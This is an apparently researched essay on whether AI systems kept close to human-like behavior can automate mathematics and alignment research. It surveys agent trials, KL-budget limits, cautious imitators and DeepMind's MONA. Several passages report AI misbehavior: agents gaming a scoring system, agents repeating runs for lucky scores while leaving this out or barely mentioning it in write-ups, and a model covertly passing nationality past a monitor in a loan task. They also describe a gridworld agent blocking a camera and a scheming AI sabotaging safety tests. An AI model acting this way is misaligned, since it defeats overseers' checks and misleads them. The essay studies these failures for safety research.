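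People had also stated all of these problems in advance and could verify the answers. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a new definition is worth having. The Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid, whom The Straits Times also quotes, said in September that AI had not yet shown the leaps of creativity that create new mathematics. Byrnes would expect this of models with frozen weights, but such leaps may also be harder to notice. If an important theorem about a question from the 1970s could go unannounced in OpenAI's own paper, a useful concept that answered no existing question would be much easier to miss.

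### The price in attempts

OpenAI and Anthropic did not limit these systems to human-like actions. The unit distance proof is good evidence that human-like steps can be enough to solve a famous problem. But a system limited to human-like actions would still have had to find those steps, and it is unclear how many attempts that would take.

In later runs, AI models readily reached similar results. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a team of agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, they produced a 22-page draft with the same central design as OpenAI's proof. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026) tested an agent on a related conjecture by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi about the sums and products one can form from a set of numbers. Mathematicians had just disproved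 this conjecture using ideas from the unit distance proof. Huang's agent planned, wrote and reviewed a proof, following general instructions that it would use for any problem.

| Problem | Model | Successful attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-product conjecture | GPT-5.5 Pro | 7 of 8 | About 132,000 reasoning tokens per attempt |
| Erdős conjecture 74 | GPT-6 Astra | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 per success |
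| Erdős conjecture 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |

Some of Huang's seven proofs were close to existing constructions and others took a different route, so there was more than one way to succeed. But these success rates are for AI models, and a limit based on human behavior depends on how often an expert would look for a counterexample and then keep to a route that works. People's long failure to solve the unit distance problem is poor evidence of that rate, because most of them were trying to prove the conjecture.

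A rough estimate can assume that a restricted system works as well as an expert and that each attempt takes 132,000 tokens, as in Huang's trials. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, as in the illustration of Bloom's four conditions, the system needs about 1.3 billion tokens on average, or 1% of what OpenAI's agents wrote while solving Navier–Stokes. If the proof takes 20 bits of hints, the system needs about 139 billion tokens, slightly more than those agents wrote. At 40 bits, it needs a million times as many as at 20 bits. Repeating independent attempts therefore becomes impractical between 20 and 40 bits.

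Checking the attempts takes more work. Wood warns that AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. A proof checker would reject the incorrect proofs, but each proof must first be translated into the checker's language. GPT-6 Astra needed 17 hours to translate and verify the Navier–Stokes proof.

Checking each stage before going on would greatly reduce the work in a long search, as in the ten-stage project described earlier. But the unit distance problem had no such check at the crucial point. Sawin showed that replacing the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system brings no improvement, so a filter that kept only promising partial results would have discarded the idea. The system would have had to continue without any sign of progress. Scientific American observes that even the few people who looked for a counterexample were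 unlikely to follow such a tedious path without some hint of success.

A limit on each step allows this kind of persistence, because a person might always do one more calculation. A limit on the whole trajectory is more restrictive, because the improbability of continuing adds up. If a person would give up half the time at each of 30 discouraging points, a system that never gives up uses about 21 nats on persistence alone, even if every calculation it makes is routine.

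## What automated alignment research requires

Proof checkers could confirm many of the mathematical results of 2026, but no program can confirm that a more capable AI system will do what people intend. This makes alignment research in some ways a harder test for a restricted system. Yet people expect a restricted system to be enough for alignment research more often than for other uses, because human researchers already do this work and mainly lack the time to do more. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. They ran one of two trials in 2026 in which Anthropic researchers set AI agents to work on alignment problems.

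### Five kinds of work

Alignment research involves several activities, and a large supply of skilled human-like work would help some of them much more than others.

An experiment might involve training a small model to deceive its users and testing whether some treatment stops it. Machine learning engineers do this kind of work every day, so AI that worked as they do could run many more experiments, given enough chips. Agents can already do part of this work alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

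Researchers also need tools, such as software for inspecting a network's internal activity. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the AI evaluator METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours of their own time as those with Opus 4.6 made in eight. Running time is easy to measure, and the task doesn't seem to require any step that no engineer would take.

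Finding flaws benefits from volume for a different reason. Only one reviewer has to spot a flaw for it to be caught. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing it, 100 independent reviewers will catch it more than 99% of the time. They may also raise hundreds of trivial or mistaken objections, and somebody has to pick out the serious one. If the reviewers are copies of one model, they may all overlook the same flaw.

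Forming new concepts is harder to speed up. For example, alignment researchers had to realize that a system might behave well in training only because doing so temporarily serves some other goal. People came up with that idea, so a sufficiently human-like AI could come up with others. But this might take years of learning about a new subject, and Byrnes doubts that a model with fixed weights can imitate that learning. Agents are also still weak at choosing what to study. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent produced five papers on questions it had chosen itself, and AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality.

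The last activity is judging arguments, such as the argument that a method which has worked on every model so far will also work on a much more capable one. More experiments on weak models don't settle this, and more reviewers don't help if they all find the same bad argument convincing. Success therefore depends on whether ordinary human judgment is good enough to evaluate these arguments.

### Can people check the work?

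If people could reliably check alignment research, they would not have to trust the AI that produced it. Yudkowsky thinks they could not check the outputs that matter most. In a list on MIRI's website, he argues that a plan people couldn't have made themselves must rely on something the AI knows about the world and they don't, so they can't work out from their own knowledge what the plan would do. His example is someone in the thirteenth century who is shown the design of an air conditioner and still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold. An AI that understands its situation could also choose its outputs to mislead the people checking them.

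Yudkowsky also has little confidence in how people judge each other's work on AI safety. He writes that the field could not recognize real progress if it happened, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

Christiano's view that checking is much easier than producing rests on practical experience in research and development. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he also expects people to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, for instance, and standards for understanding networks, which current methods don't meet. But he grants that alignment differs from most engineering. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it, so failure won't force them to solve it, and experiments don't clearly show which comparisons between weak and powerful systems hold.

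The two partly have different outputs in mind. Yudkowsky's argument fits a plan that someone carries out in the real world with no second chance. Researchers can try a new training method on small models first, and they can read a proof before anyone relies on it. His argument is also weaker against a system limited to human-like steps, since reviewers could learn the ideas behind each step. But an argument can be wrong even when every step is plausible, and people regularly miss such errors.

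Even if Christiano is right, people may not be able to check results as fast as AI produces them. Suppose an expert needs 100 hours to produce a result and five to check one. The 5,000 fast copies described earlier would produce 360,000 results a month, and checking them all would occupy about 10,800 people full time. AI would have to do most of the checking, or at least choose which results people check.

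*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI tries to deceive anyone. The paper takes the goal to be an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation of AI agents is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). Researchers can't safely test this by putting a powerful system where it could do serious harm, so they have to measure substitutes, such as honesty, and judge how much those measurements show. The paper argues that human judgment is systematically flawed on tasks like these, which have no clear criteria for success. The research would then contain undetected errors, and the final assessment could be convincing but wrong.

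More studies don't necessarily help, because they can all depend on the same mistaken assumption, just as copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A restricted system would probably share many assumptions with the people it imitates, which is a disadvantage of human-like judgment. But a system with better judgment would not easily fix this, because people would need some way to tell its insights from its confident mistakes.

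### Carlsmith's order of work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks there is a real chance of doing so, though he sees many ways to fail. He focuses especially on the problem of evaluating the research. He proposes that developers begin with research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proofs, then use it to help automate conceptual research, where neither method is available.

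Carlsmith wants automated researchers to do a huge amount of work testing ways to evaluate conceptual research. Some methods judge the output, while others examine the process that produced it. For example, researchers could plant errors in a hundred arguments, have people review them with help from AI, and count how many errors the reviewers find. If the reviewers find the errors in 95 of the arguments, the method deserves some trust on arguments whose errors nobody knows in advance, provided that natural errors resemble the planted ones.

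The first stage apparently needs only large amounts of skilled, human-like work, but it is less clear that this stage can come first. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Carlsmith had overlooked how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. If the commenter is right, the experiments may soon stall for lack of new concepts, before anyone has a good way to evaluate such concepts. A scheming AI, one that secretly opposed the project, could also sabotage the tests meant to make later work trustworthy.

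In a reply to comments, Carlsmith accepted that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. The same agents might then speed up the research that creates the danger more than the research meant to reduce it. Partly for this reason, he considers restraint in developing new capabilities extremely important, even if automated alignment research succeeds.

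### Anthropic's trials

Both Anthropic trials used problems with a numerical score, so they tested the kind of work that Carlsmith would automate first.

Wen and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The strong model had four billion weights and the weaker model half a billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Each method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. If the weaker model's accuracy were 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct answers, a method that brought it to 75% would score 0.75.

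Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because the people only tuned known methods and the agents could submit answers for scoring without limit.

The agents also exploited the scoring. An agent could discover the correct answer to a question by changing its answer and seeing whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted this or the agents' other tricks. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another worked only on the mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

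In the second trial, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising training methods for a small model. The methods reduced all ten kinds, including on tests the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten kinds. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average.

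However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The tests also missed possible side effects. The trained models followed instructions less well in all ten cases, and in five of them the drop was about ten percentage points or more. All ten still passed the check for side effects, because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

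In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version. This is encouraging for plans to use a restricted system to align a stronger successor, though the gap in ability here was small.

### Ordinary methods in large numbers

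Most of the methods the agents tried were conventional. In the second trial, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy had a model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, following an earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, which is also standard.

Wen and colleagues call a few of the agents' ideas alien. One of these keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit patterns the strong model already represents. It selects them using a standard regression, a comparison of each example with its nearest neighbors, and two other familiar measures. A statistician would recognize all four, so the idea looks more like a new combination of known methods than something no human would try. The researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to propose them. This supports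 Christiano's view for problems of this kind, although Wen and colleagues expect harder-to-check ideas if developers reward only results.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether more unusual ideas would do better by accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as novel enough. The judge rated the agents' ideas as much more novel than the human researchers' ideas. In a separate audit of the trained models' behavior, the novel method did much better than the usual one against power seeking, but worse against sycophancy.

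Testing ideas and keeping the ones that work may matter more than having an unusual source of ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) tested model-generated ideas for training language models by running them. A search that built on the successful ideas found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the standard GRPO algorithm. Using reinforcement learning to train the model that proposed the ideas raised their average quality but not the quality of the best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas.

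### When agents had to do the whole project

Agents did much worse when they had to match a successful piece of human research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarize an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In the paper's method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how slow it was. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

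Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their write-ups left this out or barely mentioned it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the paper in their training data and still did not match its results. Fable 5.1 tried the published method but abandoned it after several bad results. Since it already had an idea that worked, its main difficulty was evidently carrying it out.

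Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied projects with no numerical score. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original paper to review the result. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for analyzing tables was built to handle. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus chip time.

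The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow, although each paper contained a minor finding of some interest.

The agents' initial hypotheses resembled the original researchers' first ideas. But the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets, and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. The first agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both finished with more than half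 of their budget for model use unspent.

The study covered only two papers, and its reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, which could have biased them. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same faults. The results describe agents from mid-2026, and stronger models have come out since.

### Below or beyond an ordinary researcher?

These failures mostly suggest that valuable research does not need steps no person would take. People had already answered all three questions, so the solutions were within human reach. Good researchers would have tested a promising idea on proper data before giving it up, and kept working on a paper they knew was weak while budget remained. An agent that behaved more like them would probably have done better.

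The agents also fell short of human standards in other work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a person's work. The leading models averaged 65%. Hong (2026) later tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees.

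Epoch AI's results need careful interpretation, though, because the agents were measured against a published success. Many competent researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match it. If one skilled team in twenty would have succeeded, two such teams would both fail about 90% of the time. The scores therefore don't measure how the agents compare with an ordinary researcher. The misleading write-ups are better evidence of poor work than the scores.

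Researchers also disagree about what the agents in the other study lacked. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by members of the same team, reports that some coauthors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents couldn't move past their early conclusions or make use of criticism. Either way, the original researchers did the work without superhuman abilities. But matching them would not prove that human-like work is enough for alignment as a whole, because both questions were small enough for a few people to answer in months.

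Poor judgment in one part of the work could also cancel much of the speed gained elsewhere. If AI does 80% of a project a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes less than five times faster. So a restricted system would have to be good at choosing questions and abandoning bad approaches, as well as at engineering.

Imitation may be a poor way to teach an AI system when to give up on an idea, because the written record shows little of how researchers decide this. Wen and colleagues point out that people usually publish what succeeded and leave out the promising ideas that failed. Agents record every dead end, and Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on these logs. But the logs record the agents' own judgment, which is what most needs to improve. Somebody would have to record good researchers making these decisions to teach a system how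 they do it.

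## What a system kept within human-like behavior gives up

Designers who want a system to act like a person have to decide how far it may depart from human behavior. If they allow too little, the system loses useful abilities and often has to wait for human help, but it may stop acting like a person altogether if they allow too much.

### How a small budget can buy inhuman behavior

Designers use a KL budget to keep a system near the human policy, but they can measure the system's distance only from a learned imitation of that policy. Training is good at making the imitation give high probabilities to things people do, but much less effective at removing probability from things people never do. If the imitation gives a 1% probability to an action people never take, the human policy's divergence from the imitation can still be only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A system that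 always takes that action has an infinite divergence from the human policy, but its divergence from the imitation is only 4.6 nats.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that this problem can become severe in new situations. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave. The predictor initially halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length, then shifts weight toward the programs that best predict the data.

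For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer program can make identical predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predict whatever actions would earn the most reward. Data from before the event can't count against the longer program, because both programs' predictions are the same until then. If the additional code takes 300 bits, a system that waits for the event and then pursues only reward uses at most about 208 nats, however long it continues. A system that averages a tenth of a nat per token uses almost five times as much over 10,000 tokens.

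The penalty depends on how much code it takes to describe the reward and the event, not on how well the demonstrators behaved. Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest event yet to happen becomes more complicated only extremely slowly as data accumulate, so more data hardly help. Self-driving cars similarly keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

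Nobody can build the ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained a system to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. The teacher could depart from Mixtral's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

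An empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and because it is so short, many more rewards fit in the conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student did the same. Much of the budget was used in the first few turns, because once the conversation had gone silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too little to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it moving toward silence, with moderate success.

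Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | System with the larger budget judged better | System with the larger budget judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against plain Mixtral | 11% | 4% |
| 10 nats against plain Mixtral | 15% | 29% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% | 14% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a one-in-22,000 chance into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." So the trained teacher was probably more than 10 nats from how real people behave, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral. The silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same total budget, and it was more common with a budget of 20 nats.

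The experiment confirms only part of the theory. The theorem relies on reward-maximizing behavior being simple to describe, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The system was also too weak to do anything worse than ignore a student. But the limit on the system was stricter than the usual penalty per token. When Cohen and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, it no longer restrained the system once the system found a rewarding enough strategy, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this also stopped the system from learning.

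A forum commenter suggested applying the limit to summaries as well as to tokens. Each silent turn looks normal after the one before, but "the teacher ignores the student throughout" would be a very unusual summary. This might catch the failure if the model of human summaries doesn't have the same gaps as the model of human tokens.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary base policy with a cautious one, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had developed earlier. The cautious imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help.

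| | Wait | Operate | Try a new drug | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 60% | 35% | 5% | – |
| Hypothesis 3 | 50% | 10% | 40% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 50% | 10% | 5% | 35% |

The imitator weights each hypothesis about the doctor by how plausible the evidence makes it, then ranks them by weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a set fraction of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If the true description of the doctor is among the hypotheses, and the designers set the fraction low enough, that description will very probably stay in the group forever. While it is there, the lowest probability any hypothesis in the group gives an action can't be higher than the true one. A KL budget measured from the cautious imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the doctor, and no finite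 budget allows an action the doctor would never take.

Requests for help become rarer as the imitator learns. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, is finite. The chance of asking can therefore be 10% or higher at only a finite number of steps, since each of them adds at least 0.001 to the sum. But the number of requests may grow without limit. If the chance of asking at step t is 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes is finite, yet the imitator asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps and two million times in the first trillion.

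Asking people for help could take up a lot of their time. Suppose 5,000 fast copies each make a decision every six seconds and ask for help with one decision in a thousand. Together they would ask 72,000 questions a day. At five minutes per answer, that is full-time work for 750 people. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person also loses the equivalent of 50 minutes of human work while it waits for each answer. The copies would probably ask most often about unfamiliar problems, where hypotheses about people differ most. Those are also the problems people most want advanced AI to help with.

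Caution also makes rare good actions use more of the allowed divergence from human behavior, because the imitator can't distinguish a rare insight from a rare blunder. If experts would take some brilliant step once in 10,000 times, always taking it uses 9.2 nats of KL divergence from the experts. If they would take it only once in a billion times under one plausible hypothesis, a cautious imitator uses 20.7 nats for the same step.

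Nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator, or approximate it well, for a large language model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start. But Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every plausible explanation of the data. They write that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance," only one to performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

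### Rewarding what an overseer expects

Google DeepMind researchers have tested a different limit, which concerns what people can recognize as useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its current reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. The system can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking step now because it makes cheating possible ten steps later. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment:

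MONA reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval of the step

The overseer estimates how useful a step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out. A step that sets up a later trick gets no extra reward unless the overseer also thinks it useful. The system still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

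In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. The program earned up to one point, depending on how many of those tests it passed. The model was also rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both results are averages over ten training runs.

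The second task was to decide on invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the nationality 100% of the time, so a model could score higher by secretly passing the nationality along. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did this by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one, then using that hint to make the decision. A monitor that penalized references to nationality barely penalized this, giving penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

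In the third task, a simple program on a small grid earned one point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the program blocked the camera with one box and then put both boxes in the hole, for nearly twice the intended reward. With MONA and accurate approval, it delivered one box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added a lot of random error to the approval, the program failed unless it could also plan several steps ahead for reward. Letting it plan further ahead improved its performance, but once it could plan far enough ahead, it blocked the camera again.

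These results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based their approval of each rewritten application on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear or writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers. It also gives the model a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

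### The strategies an overseer would reject

MONA allows many steps that people would be very unlikely to take. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be able to exceed imitation learning, because an overseer can often recognize a good plan without being able to think of it. But MONA gives up good plans that nobody can recognize as good. The researchers think a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. The decisive step in the unit distance proof might have had the same problem, since an overseer who shared Tsimerman's doubts would probably have given it little approval.

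Designers can get some of these strategies back by improving the overseer. In the safest kind of approval, the overseer judges whether a step would help them finish the task personally, which rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. Judging how useful the step will be if the AI continues is less restrictive. An overseer could also hire a research team or set up a prediction market, in which people bet on the result. But in the loan task, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the cheating without understanding why. The system could also explain each step before the overseer judges it, which might get some surprising good ideas approved but would also get persuasive bad ones approved more often.

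The size of a step matters here too. The overseer may miss cheating inside a step as large as a whole research project, but if each step is a single line of calculation, the overseer has to judge thousands of lines whose value becomes clear only at the end. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that people can evaluate accurately. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think the dangers of those systems are limited and developers can still detect and correct most cheating.

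### Normal ends and abnormal means

One forum commenter argued that the proposal by Cohen and colleagues works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. On this view, designers of a superhuman system need a direct way to tell good results from bad ones, and similarity to human behavior is a poor substitute. Another commenter replied that rewards have a similar weakness. If a new situation is enough like past ones for the old reward to make sense, the commenter said, people can probably also work out what normal behavior would be there.

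The first commenter answered that people can reward a good result even if the steps to it look strange. This is a good answer for chess, where the result contains everything the players care about, but a weaker one for curing malaria. Suppose an AI ends the disease by releasing a modified mosquito. Health records would show within a few years that the cases had stopped, but damage to other species might take decades to appear. People would have to judge the release partly by examining the steps that led to it, which is harder when those steps are unfamiliar.

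In cases like the unit distance proof, where people could probably have taken every step, keeping a system within human-like behavior makes a result harder to get but not impossible.

### Whether developers still stay near a base policy

According to Cohen and colleagues, the developers of all the leading language models used a KL penalty in 2024, but some now train without one. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still use one for their newest models or, if they do, how strong it is.

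A model penalized heavily for departing from its base model could still behave in ways unlike a human, because the base model may not be very human. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text, as creating "an alien mind" with abilities that are hard to foresee. In his account, reinforcement learning and similar methods mostly draw out abilities the pretrained model already has. A developer could therefore stay close to a base model for reasons of cost or stability and still get a system that behaves in ways no one expected.

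### When a restricted system stays competitive

A restricted system usually needs more attempts to succeed than an unrestricted one. Whether this matters depends on the cost of checking an attempt and on what happens when something goes wrong. Suppose a restricted system succeeds once in 100 attempts, an unrestricted system succeeds once in two, and each attempt costs $10. The restricted system's attempts carry almost no risk, but each attempt by the unrestricted system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 million in damage.

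| | Restricted system | Unrestricted system |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per success, with free automatic checks | $1,000 | $20 |
| The same, if each check is a $100,000 laboratory trial | $10 million | $200,000 |
| With free checks and expected damage included | $1,000 | $20,020 |

When checking an answer is free, the restricted system costs fifty times as much per success. Nobody would mind paying $1,000 instead of $20 for a proof of a famous theorem, but customers would choose the rival for routine programming. When each check is a laboratory trial, the ratio is the same but the difference is almost $10 million, which could decide whether a company can afford the project. When answers can't be checked, extra attempts are useless. Someone who has to act on the first answer gets a good one 1% of the time from the restricted system and 50% of the time from its rival.

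Counting the damage makes the restricted system about twenty times cheaper than the unrestricted one. But a developer will count the damage only if it has to pay for it. If the damage falls on other people, the developer pays $1,000 with the restriction and $20 without it, so it has a strong reason to drop the restriction.

These conditions favor restricted systems most in mathematics and in software with formal specifications, where computers can check results easily. They favor them less in medicine, where errors are harmful and reliable checks are expensive. Direct competition is the hardest case. A trading program that makes good decisions can still lose money to one that makes slightly better decisions, and neither gets repeated attempts at the same moment in the market.

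In alignment research, a low-risk system is valuable because mistakes could be extremely harmful, but extra attempts can't make up for weak judgment when nobody can reliably check the conclusions. A single estimate for all work, such as Christiano's roughly even odds that imitating human thought would be competitive, hides large differences between uses.

### Rules for rivals

A developer that restricts its systems when its competitors don't can keep doing so only while its lead lasts, and countries face the same problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months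 behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American advances. Slower American progress would give them less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

Rules that apply to every developer would reduce this pressure. Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to distinguish between methods, because they think governments will have to restrict the spread of AI that plans over the long term to maximize a reward, and that burdensome rules for imitation learners would only delay this. Under such rules, imitators would face fewer rivals that plan without limits. But the leading language models begin as imitators and then go through reinforcement learning, often on long tasks. Regulators would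 need to decide how much of this training turns an imitator into a planner, and a KL limit would be an unreliable test for the reasons Cohen and his coauthors give.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting AI's abilities instead of its methods in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people keep control. Pachocki had earlier suggested a way to measure progress toward such limits. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for instance by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

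Pachocki's main measure is perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 to 47%. OpenAI reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He acknowledges that developers use different test data, and that perplexity doesn't capture the large gains from letting a model reason in writing.

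Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's data and publishes Anthropic's own, but describes three drawbacks of using pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) as a limit. The first is that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured on an internal Anthropic index.

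| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress came from something other than pretraining.

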